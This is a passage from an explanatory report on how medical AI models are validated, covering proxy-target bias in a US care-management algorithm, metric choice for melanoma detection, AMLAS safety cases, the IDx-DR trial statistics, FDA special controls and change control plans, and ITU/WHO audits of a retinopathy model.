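Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Switching from total costs to chronic conditions would have meant predicting costs somewhat less accurately, since the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic conditions model.

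The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With the researchers' suggested target, which combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

The new target isn't perfect either. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a re-analysis of the same data, uses chronic conditions as its reference but calls that choice "itself imperfect". It also found that using cost to measure need produced quite different error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients. Enrolled patients get closer supervision, which can lead to more care and higher bills, so acting on a measurement can make it less valid.

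Tests can help catch a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that picked the least biased of the three targets using data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. But someone must first suspect the target and have an alternative to compare it with. When a developer has only the proxy, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that leaving out some predictors can make a risk score both more accurate and more equitable. This is because extra predictors can help a model predict the part of cost that has nothing to do with need.

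Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, go further and argue that the algorithm would have passed a conventional check of construct validity, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That seems wrong if the stated concept is need, since cost then fails several of the checks in the table. They are more convincing on the broader point that construct validity concerns whether a measurement fits its concept and can't establish that the concept is the right one. For example, a program meant to help those who would *benefit* most might reasonably pass over some of the sickest patients, if extra nursing would do little for them.

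### Choosing and combining metrics

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that remain even when the target is sound: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Their example is software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and they begin with an app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy".

The app may be excellent, but that figure alone can't show it, for the same reason that a program could clear every retinal patient and still be 90% accurate. If 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no" is 99.8% accurate. The Associated Press headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite described the figure as the app's accuracy in "ruling out cancer", which sounds more like a negative predictive value. The program that always answers "no" scores 99.8% on that measure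 too.

Now compare the useless program with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, first in this population and then among 10,000 patients at a skin clinic where 20% have melanoma. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.)

| | Population, always "no" | Population, 90/90 model | Clinic, always "no" | Clinic, 90/90 model |
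|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Melanomas found | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 2 | 2,000 | 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 998 | 0 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | – | 1.8% | – | 69% |

In the general population, the useless program is almost ten percentage points more accurate than the real model. This happens because every error counts the same toward accuracy, whether it is a missed melanoma or an unnecessary appointment. A developer who reports only accuracy is in effect assuming that these errors are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

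One alternative is to count each missed melanoma as U errors instead of one. The useless program then scores 20U and the real model scores 2U + 998. The real model is better if

20U > 2U + 998, or U > 55.4.

So anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than about 55 false alarms should prefer the model. In the clinic the break-even point is only 0.44, so the model is preferable on almost any view of how the two errors compare. These break-even points can be calculated, but people have to decide what U should be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject the exercise because it assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficient use of appointments.

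Balancing several metrics raises the same problem in a form that is harder to see. Developers often combine sensitivity (also called recall) with positive predictive value (precision) into a single number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms).

At the clinic, the 90/90 model has an F1 of 78%. A second model that finds only 1,400 of the 2,000 melanomas, but raises 178 false alarms, also has an F1 of 78%. It misses 600 melanomas, compared with 200 for the first model. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would think the two models were equally good.

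A version of the score, Fβ, lets the developer give more weight to missed cases. With β = 2, the models score 85% and 73%. But the effect of β is non-linear, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that an outsider would struggle to infer the developer's priorities from such a score. They favor reporting each metric separately. This makes the results clearer, but someone still has to set a pass mark for each metric and decide which ones to be strict about.

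### Test data and pass marks

A score describes the people in the test set, so the developer's choice of test set determines whose results are measured well. The usual method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of certain characteristics the same in the training and test data. It works for one or two characteristics, but with more, the groups soon have too few patients. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 groups. With only 20 melanomas in the test set, at least 28 of those groups have none, and nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity for them. The developer therefore has to decide which characteristics matter most. If each is checked separately, a model that fails older women with dark skin may still look fine for women, for older people and for people with dark skin.

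Some of these decisions look purely technical, such as how to split a dataset into training and test sets. If the dataset has several photographs of each patient, a developer can assign the photographs one by one or keep each patient's photographs together. Keeping them together gives a better estimate of how the model will perform on new patients, but it makes it harder to balance the test set by features of the photographs, such as the camera used.

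Finally, the developer has to set a pass mark, which means deciding how much harm to accept. If the model must do as well as a doctor, the developer still has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one, because dermatologists vary. A model may also beat them on one metric and lose on another. Suppose the clinic's dermatologists find 95% of melanomas and correctly clear 85% of healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients, they would miss 100 melanomas and raise 1,200 false alarms. If the 90/90 model replaced them, the clinic would miss 100 more melanomas and avoid 400 false alarms. That is a bad trade for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

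The comparison also depends on what the model is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, and everyone else sees a dermatologist only if their family doctor notices something. A model that takes over the annual checks should do better than the dermatologists. One that only supports the family doctor could be less accurate and still help, because those patients would otherwise get no specialist check. One argument for holding software to a higher standard than doctors is that patients may find its decisions harder to contest.

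So whether the 90/90 model is "accurate enough" depends on where it is used and on who is asking. As a replacement for the clinic's dermatologists it probably isn't. As a screening app for the general population, it would find 18 of the 20 melanomas, which those 18 people would be very glad of. But about 55 of every 56 people it alarmed would be healthy, and a dermatology department with a long waiting list might have to delay other patients in order to see them all. (And two models with identical scores may still flag different people.)

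### Robustness of what, and to what?

Robustness needs all these decisions and some more. Tamponi and colleagues start from the common idea that a robust model is one whose output changes little when its input changes a little. They find it too abstract to use, and divide it into two questions: which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what"), and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). A testable requirement then looks something like this:

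M(original) − M(changed) ≤ d, for every change on a list.

The developer has to choose the metric M, the list of changes, and the largest acceptable drop d.

The choice of metric can reverse the result. Suppose the retinal model is tested on 100 people with disease and 900 without, and a cheaper camera produces darker photographs that lower the model's scores. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, while specificity rises from 90% to 94%. The model now classifies 80 + 846 = 926 people correctly instead of 900, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 92.6%, even though it misses 20 people with disease instead of 10. A manufacturer could truthfully report that accuracy is robust to the change of camera.

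Tamponi and colleagues base the list of changes on the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the setting and the patients. A system that reads CT scans, for example, may have to work with different scanners, body sizes and radiation doses. The type of data determines the form of a disturbance, so a tester might blur an image but put typing errors into a text. The model matters because designs have different weaknesses. Batch normalization, a common training technique, has improved accuracy in some image models while making them easier to fool.

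A comparison of two published studies shows how much the resulting tests can differ. Both used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers worried about deliberate manipulation, so they ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each and counted how often the attacks succeeded. The other looked for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers worried about a change of population, so they trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on both Chinese and American images. Neither test would reveal much about the other system's main risk.

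Both studies measured robustness as the change in AUC, which doesn't show how many more patients a product would miss at its own cut-off. In the tuberculosis study, according to Tamponi and colleagues, the Chinese dataset contained confirmed tuberculosis, while the American one contained features associated with tuberculosis. A drop in performance between them could therefore come from the new population or from the new definition of a positive case. A robustness test also needs a valid target that stays the same before and after the change.

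A tester must also decide whether to look at the average case or the worst one. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, choose the worst. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, and search a large set C of conceivable inputs for the greatest disagreement:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C.

Here D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The set includes rare inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, which would barely affect an average. Wei and colleagues treat a large disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than proof of danger, since the new model may have found something useful that the old one missed. For a screening program, averages matter because they determine how many people lose their sight, but a worst-case search could reveal a type of patient the model always gets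 wrong.

### Are these choices too political for a test?

Many of these decisions are about values, so testing may not be able to settle what "accurate" or "safe" should mean. Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that measurement is already a hidden form of governance, because it builds social and political values into systems where few people see them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes AI benchmarks on similar grounds, concluding that many are largely useless or misleading because nobody has shown that they measure what they are supposed to.

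The objection is correct about some disputes, and mathematics can show why. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Later papers proved that a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when reoffending rates differ between groups. The melanoma model shows the same effect. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in the population and the clinic, but its alarms are right 1.8% of the time in the population and 69% of the time in the clinic. If these were two ethnic groups with different rates of melanoma, testing could not show which kind of equality the law should require.

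Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well a measurement captures an agreed meaning. Whether a missed melanoma is worse than 55 false alarms is a dispute about meaning, so a test can't settle it. But testing is the only good way to find out whether sensitivity drops on a cheaper camera, which is a dispute of the second kind. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, rather than in mathematical terms that exclude the people a system affects most.

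A written test plan has to name a target, a metric, a group of patients and a pass mark, so critics can object to any of them. A product tested without a plan still contains value judgments. Any model that sorts patients has a cut-off, which trades missed cases against false alarms even if no one has discussed it.

Still, a choice that is written down may go unchallenged. The American algorithm's use of cost was known, and it was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one. The bias came to light when outside researchers obtained the scores and inputs along with the patients' health records. The manufacturer, which hadn't found the problem itself, accepted their findings and worked with them on a fix.

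The AI Act's duty to justify metrics would cover part of this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want manufacturers to record the value judgements too, and how they translated each one into the evaluation. Adebamowo and colleagues have written ten questions for journal editors and ethics committees, which a notified body could easily use as well. One is whether a proxy might reflect access, cost or referral patterns instead of the intended clinical concept. A manufacturer that had to answer that question would have had trouble defending cost as a proxy for "need".

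## How does technical validation turn a goal into a test that a system can fail?

Even with a sound target, a sensible metric and a fair test set, a developer may not know whether a good score means that patients are safe. That depends on how errors lead to harm, so safety engineers start from the harm and work back to what each part of a system must do to prevent it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapts this approach to machine learning. The method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, comes from the University of York and has six stages, from setting the scope to putting the model into use. It covers any safety-critical field, including cars and aircraft. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has a supplement for medicine, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of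 Machine Learning*. The retinal model, with invented numbers, can show how the steps fit together.

### From "the device shall be safe" to a requirement for the model

The manufacturer first defines the intended purpose. Suppose the model decides, without a specialist, which adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy need an appointment at an eye clinic. Trained staff in family doctors' practices take the photographs on one named camera. Hawkins and colleagues also want the manufacturer to describe how closely an independent clinician checks the output. In this example nobody checks it, so a case the model misses will probably go unnoticed until the next screening.

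The next step is to find the hazards, and the NHS supplement lists six techniques for this. In a simple one, the Structured What If Technique, engineers and clinicians go through the patient's visit and ask what could go wrong. For example, they ask what happens if the photograph shows only half the retina, if the patient mentions blurred vision but the nurse trusts the model's "no referral" anyway, or if the referral letter never goes out. The supplement recommends including clinicians because engineers and safety staff are unlikely to find the right hazards in time by themselves.

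The team derives safety requirements from the hazards for the whole system, including the staff and the clinic's procedures. Many of these requirements have little to do with the model. For an automatic drug pump in intensive care, the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* lists examples such as a manual override and training that maintains clinicians' skills in case the pump fails. For retinal screening, the team might require staff to refer any patient who has symptoms, whatever the model's output, or whose photographs are still unreadable after several attempts.

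The team also needs a limit on the remaining risk. AMLAS doesn't set one. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk as an input, which can come from the performance of an existing system, existing standards, or the judgement of experts and users. Suppose patients, eye specialists and the health service agree that no more than 1 in 1,250 people screened may lose sight because screening failed to refer them.

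The requirement for the model then follows by arithmetic. A limit of 1 in 1,250 is 0.8 per 1,000. If one in twenty patients with missed disease loses sight before the next appointment, the system may miss 16 patients per 1,000 screened. The team expects lost letters and similar failures to account for one of them, which leaves 15 for the model. If 100 people in every 1,000 have referable disease, the model may miss 15 of those 100, so its sensitivity must be at least 85%. In general,

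Se ≥ 1 − (r/h − e) / p,

where r is the acceptable risk per person screened, h is the chance that a missed patient loses sight, e is the share of people screened whom the rest of the system fails to refer, and p is the prevalence of the disease.

The sensitivity required by the formula depends heavily on the intended purpose. In a population where 20% have referable disease, the same limit on risk requires a sensitivity of 92.5%. The result also depends on h, which nobody knows very precisely. If one in ten missed patients loses sight instead of one in twenty, the model needs a sensitivity of 93%. The 85% is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, but a notified body can at least see those assumptions and ask where they came from.

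Manufacturers don't necessarily derive a model's requirements from a safety assessment of the whole system. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two health AI firms, one making software that reads mammograms and the other predicting which patients will need unplanned care. Both firms understood the idea of such an assessment, but neither explicitly based its model's requirements on one. They mostly judged safety by performance metrics. The second firm, for example, required an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death. Two firms are a tiny sample, and one of the creators of AMLAS co-wrote the review, but the finding fits the general habit of starting from the metric.

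### Writing the requirement down

Before testing, the manufacturer has to specify the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the retinal model, relevance might mean photographs from the named camera, and completeness might mean including patients with cataracts. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance concerns how many patients of each kind the data contain. The manufacturer then needs separate datasets for developing the model, comparing candidate models and final verification. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could tune the model to it, so the manufacturer logs how it kept the data from them.

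"The device shall be safe" can now become something like this:

> Version 1.0 of the model, with its cut-off fixed in advance, shall detect referable diabetic retinopathy with a sensitivity above 85%. The test shall include at least 500 adults with the disease. Trained staff shall photograph their eyes with the named camera, at five or more practices that supplied no development data. Three retinal specialists shall agree on the reference grade for each person. The model passes if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is above 85%.

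This requirement needs a second one for specificity, because a model that flagged everyone would pass it. AMLAS also always calls for robustness requirements, such as that the model still passes on slightly blurred photographs.

The date of the document matters almost as much as its wording. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommends defining the clinical outcomes before development begins, preferably in public, so that developers can't switch to more convenient ones later. A manufacturer that sets the pass mark at 80% after seeing a result of 84% hasn't really tested the system.

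### Why the requirement asks for 500 patients

If a model detects 90 of 100 diseased patients, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. The method for calculating it should produce a range containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. With an observed share p̂ among n patients, and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

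(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The same observed sensitivity supports very different claims, depending on n:

| Cases detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | Shows more than 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | No |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | No |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Barely |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | Yes |

If the test includes 500 diseased patients, a model must detect at least 441 of them to meet the requirement. This threshold is arbitrary, as every pass mark is, but both the manufacturer and the notified body can calculate it before anyone runs the test.

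The table may suggest that 200 patients are enough. But a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% will often detect slightly fewer than 180 of 200 by bad luck, so it would have little better than an even chance of passing. To have an 85% chance, the manufacturer needs roughly

n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

diseased patients, where p₀ is the sensitivity to rule out and p₁ is the true sensitivity it expects. For 85% and 90% this gives about 410. If one person in ten has the disease, the manufacturer has to screen about 4,100 people to find them. This explains why small firms may prefer a lower p₀.

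The sample size, n, is the number of patients, not photographs. A system tends to be right on both photographs of a person's eyes or wrong on both, so 500 photographs of 250 people provide less information than 500 photographs of 500 people.

### What other tests add

Sensitivity and specificity leave several questions open, and each of the other common tests answers one of them.

Calibration matters if an eye clinic uses the model's scores to explain each patient's risk or to decide how long someone can wait. A program that only outputs "refer" or "do not refer" can be badly calibrated without hurting anyone, as long as its cut-off is right. Morley and colleagues similarly distinguish software that sorts patients by urgency, which mainly has to separate them well, from software that informs a shared decision about treatment.

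Subgroup tests check whether a model performs worse for some groups of patients than it does on average. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure that had impressive results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. These tests need large samples too. If 50 of the 500 diseased patients belong to one ethnic group and the model detects 45 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group starts at 79%, so the manufacturer can't claim the required 85% for that group.

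Tests of label quality show how far to trust the answers in the test set. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same retinal model had 30% fewer errors when researchers checked it against labels that three retinal specialists had settled by discussion rather than by majority vote.

Checks for data mismatch compare the test data with the patients and equipment the model will be used with. The NHS supplement warns manufacturers not to assume that old records from the intended clinic are unbiased, because staff, equipment and patients change. It also recommends a requirement on "data drift", in which live data gradually move away from the training data. A test before sale can't rule out drift, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to agree on who will monitor it.

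### Assurance cases

AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete worked example for a car's automatic pedestrian brake. The manufacturer shows how they fit together in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

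The argument is structured as a tree. For the retinal model, the top claim is that the model meets the safety requirements the team has given it, in the practices and on the camera described. Two claims below support it. The first is that those requirements correctly translate the ones for the whole system, and the second is that the model satisfies each of them. The second claim branches into performance and robustness, and each branch ends in a test result. Side branches contain the case that the data and the development process were good enough. A reviewer who doubts the 85% can follow the tree up to the assumption that one in twenty missed patients loses sight, and challenge that assumption.

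English health services already use this format. Laher and colleagues note that two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a clinical safety case. But an assurance case is only as strong as its weakest branch, and the manufacturer has an interest in making every branch look strong. AMLAS also takes the model's safety requirements as given, so the safety case for the whole system has to show that they are the right ones. A manufacturer could fill in all 34 items correctly for a model with a badly chosen target.

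### The IDx-DR trial

American regulators have required tests of this kind for years, without using AMLAS. The best-known case is IDx-DR, a retinal program much like the one in the example. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind its authorisation. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA gave input on the endpoints, statistics and design.

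From January to July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A separate company locked the software and held the results, so that IDx could not change the software or see the results during the trial. Certified photographers then took wider photographs and retinal scans of the same people. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output.

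Partway through, the practices recruited additional people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough diseased participants, and the researchers corrected the specificity figure for this. Of the 819 participants they could fully analyse, 198 had "more than mild" retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina, and the software detected 173 of them. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

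Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity exceeded their endpoints of 85% and 82.5%. But the statistical test used lower thresholds. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers used the higher figures as the expected performance when calculating the sample size. With p₀ = 75% and p₁ = 85%, the formula above gives 149 diseased participants, the number in their plan. The trial therefore showed that sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. Showing a sensitivity above 85% at the same observed rate would have required about 870 diseased participants.

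This doesn't make IDx-DR a bad product. The specificity result exceeds even the higher figure. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, by the same grading scale. But "endpoint: 85%" is not a guaranteed minimum, and a regulator who wanted one would have needed a much larger trial.

The trial also shows why the rules for missing data belong in the requirement. The software rejected the photographs of 33 people who had a reference grade, and 10 of these people had the disease. If a practice refers everyone with unreadable photographs, those 10 are not missed. If it sends them home, the software's sensitivity is effectively 173 of 208, or 83%. Another 40 participants had no complete reference grade. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, the lower bound of the interval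 for sensitivity would have been 76.7%, still above 75%.

A nearly identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop of ten percentage points to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. All three are data mismatches that a test on the laboratory photographs would have missed. The subgroup results are less informative. The researchers found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people were Asian, and probably about three of them had the disease.

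### Special controls

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The agency's decision document, reproduced in Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with its own regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100. The regulation puts these devices in class II, the middle US risk class, and lists "special controls" for them. Special controls are requirements for one device type that apply on top of general ones, such as registration and good manufacturing practice.

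The special controls connect the vague legal phrase to a test. When the FDA created a similar regulation for radiology software, it determined that the special controls, together with the general ones, "will provide reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device" (FDA, 2020). A manufacturer of that type of device that skips a required test has therefore failed to provide the assurance that the law demands.

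*Diagnostic Devices*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires makers of retinal software to test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use. They must give a confidence interval for each figure, and may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. They must also measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, provide a training program for users, and test whether the program works. The label must report the results and describe the study's patients and clinical setting.

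The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, so a manufacturer could follow every instruction on statistics and report a sensitivity of 60%. The FDA could still refuse the product, since later devices of the same type normally have to show "substantial equivalence" to one already on the market. IDx-DR's results therefore probably serve as an informal benchmark, although a competitor can't look up how far below them its own results may fall.

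Later trials have kept much of the format. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a 2023 trial of IDx-DR's successor at eight primary care practices, again with FDA input. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but the researchers registered the endpoints on 29 March, after enrolment had begun on 3 March. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three prospective studies, with over 1,200 patients, in which a rival company tested its program for detecting the same "more than mild" level of disease.

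### Pass marks for radiology triage

Radiology triage software looks for urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, and alerts clinicians so that they read those scans first. Its regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires test protocols fixed in advance, pass/fail criteria, and evidence that the software provides effective triage, but again it doesn't require a particular score.

Manufacturers' filings for this software do contain numbers. Innolitics, a company that publishes overviews of FDA filings, describes one for software that detects collapsed lungs, which had to achieve an AUC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Innolitics attributes these figures to the special controls for the FDA product code QFM, which covers many triage products. They aren't in the regulation's text, so they more likely reflect what FDA reviewers have come to expect. Filings also differ in how they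 apply such figures. According to Innolitics, a second triage product had a goal of at least 80% for sensitivity and specificity, while a third, for chest X-rays, required the *lower end* of each confidence interval to exceed 85%, which is much harder to achieve with a small sample.

The FDA (2025) file on Annalise Enterprise, a triage program for chest X-rays, is an example of a successful application. The manufacturer tested the program on 3,252 cases from four American hospital networks. At least two radiologists labelled each case, and a third settled disagreements. The manufacturer reported results for five findings at several cut-offs. For collapsed lung at one middle cut-off, sensitivity was 95.0% and specificity was 94.1%. No confidence interval for sensitivity or specificity in the file extends below 80.8%, which suggests that the manufacturer chose its cut-offs to keep every interval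 above 80%.

The file also has weaknesses. The manufacturer had already used the test cases in three earlier applications. They were separate from the training data, but a company that keeps reusing a test set can gradually learn what works on it. The summary also concludes that the software provides effective triage for "non-contrast brain CT studies", although the product only reads chest X-rays. This sentence was presumably left over from another application and should have been caught, but it doesn't affect the results.

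### Acceptance criteria for future versions

A test result applies to the version tested. If the manufacturer retrains the retinal model on photographs from a second camera, the old figure of 90% may no longer hold. The regulation for retinal software requires a protocol that describes what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes in its original application which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects might be. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application each time. The retinal plan might allow retraining for the second camera if the new version passes the 85% requirement on fresh photographs from both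 cameras. The manufacturer couldn't release a version under the plan if it failed that test.

If a validation plan only requires each version's sensitivity to be no more than one percentage point below the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 85% and pass every time. Setting a fixed minimum, or comparing each version with the original, prevents this.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced the first final version of December 2024. Its recommendations don't bind manufacturers, but some binding regulations now cover future changes. A regulation published in June 2025, for software that helps operators take better medical images, requires a protocol with the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing later changes.

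In June 2026 the FDA added a regulation for software that takes measurements from medical images, a device type defined as having a change control plan. Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) gives 17 June as the effective date, though the classification had applied since February 2023. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires manufacturers to document the planned changes and test each one against the performance requirements in the plan. Each plan sets its own figures for those requirements. But the label must give a version history and the software's current performance, so a hospital can check whether the version it uses today still performs as well as the one it bought.

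## What did trial audits of health models find?

A manufacturer preparing an FDA application can plan its data, records and tests around what the regulator will ask for. Many health models are started without such a plan, and it is unclear whether outsiders can still test them properly afterwards. In 2020, a team of test engineers tried to do so with three existing models.

The engineers worked within the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization ran from 2018 to 2023. In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) explain that many guidelines for assessing health models already existed, but they knew of no one who had applied a quality guideline of this kind to existing models. They called this the "paper-to-practice gap".

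### The four steps

The team put out a call for participation and chose three models whose developers could share the model and test data. Each audit had four steps. First, the developer sent the model and data. The engineers then tried to understand them using a questionnaire on topics such as intended use, data and ethics, which took developers between half an hour and two hours to fill in. The third step was the audit itself, with tests for bias, interpretability and robustness, and the fourth was a report in a standard template.

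The report ended with recommendations rather than a pass or fail. The engineers had no legal power over the developers, who could ignore the recommendations.

### A retinopathy model that did not look for early disease

A company based in the United States and India had built a model much like the retinal program in earlier examples. In the questionnaire, the company said the purpose was to find out whether AI can detect diabetic retinopathy *at an early stage*, to assist primary care. But the model only sorted photographs into "normal" and "retinopathy", which the auditors pointed out isn't early detection. The company had also grouped mild retinopathy with the normal photographs for training, so the model learned to classify patients in the earliest stage of the disease as normal. That grouping would be reasonable for a program that decides who needs referral, which the company described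 elsewhere in the paperwork as its original goal.

On 848 test photographs, half of them with disease, the model's sensitivity was 89.2% and its specificity was 89.9%. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the company had removed ungradable photographs from the test set, and by its own estimate 10–20% of images are ungradable. It also didn't say how many eye specialists had labelled the images, or whether the patients came from hospitals or routine diabetes care. It reported that the model performed about as well as a clinician, but gave no details of the comparison.

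The test set may not have been independent either. One field of the report card lists 82,010 images, but another gives a total of 4,240, with 20% set aside for validation during development. That 20% is 848 images, the same number as in the test set. If they are the same images, the company may have tuned the model on the ones the auditors later used to test it. Oala and colleagues call the test images a holdout set and don't discuss the matching numbers.

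The report card also had a field for safety implications, which covered secure servers and encrypted web access. The field for harms still read "TBD".

### The fairness band and the group of six

To look for bias, the auditors used Aequitas, an open-source tool that compares each group of patients with a reference group, in this case the largest one. It divides the group's error rate by the reference group's rate and calls the result fair if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. These are the results by recorded duration of diabetes, with counts worked out from the published rates:

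| Years with diabetes | People | Missed, of those with disease | Ratio | Diseased, of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 538 | 26 of 266 (10%) | 1.00 | 26 of 273 (10%) |
| 1–10 | 170 | 10 of 57 (18%) | 1.79 | 10 of 109 (9%) |
| 11–19 | 97 | 5 of 73 (7%) | 0.70 | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 20–29 | 37 | 5 of 23 (22%) | 2.22 | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| 30 or more | 6 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.00 | 0 of 1 (0%) |

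Every group except the reference group failed on missed disease, including the six people with the longest history of diabetes, for whom the model made no mistakes. Their miss rate was zero, so its ratio to the reference rate was also zero, below the minimum of 0.8. This group could not have passed whatever the model did, because even one miss among its five diseased people would have given a miss rate of 20%, about twice the reference rate and above the passing range. With this reference rate, a group needs at least nine diseased people before any result can pass.

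The larger ratios deserve more attention, but they also come from a handful of patients. The 22% in the 20–29 group is five people, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%, which includes the reference group's rate. The model also missed 17% of diseased people aged 70 or over, compared with 8% of those in their fifties, but the 17% is four people out of 23. These results don't establish that the model performs worse on these patients, but they are good reasons to collect more photographs of older patients and of people who have had diabetes for decades.

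In the 11–19 group, the model missed a smaller share of people with the disease than in the reference group, but its "no disease" results were wrong twice as often because the disease was more common in that group.

The auditors also couldn't find out whether people in the reference group, the 63% with a recorded diabetes duration of zero years, had just developed the disease or didn't have it at all.

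The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. The one for overall sensitivity, 87.0% to 91.2%, matches a calculation based on all 848 photographs, but sensitivity should be calculated only from the 424 with disease. The correct interval is about 86% to 92%. The difference is small here, but the same error matters much more in a group of 37.

### What does a frost test say about a retinal camera?

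For robustness, the auditors distorted the photographs in 16 ways, at three strengths each, and counted wrong answers. They summarized each distortion as a "corruption error". If E is the share of wrong answers on the original photographs, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the shares at the three strengths, then

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ − 3E) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃).

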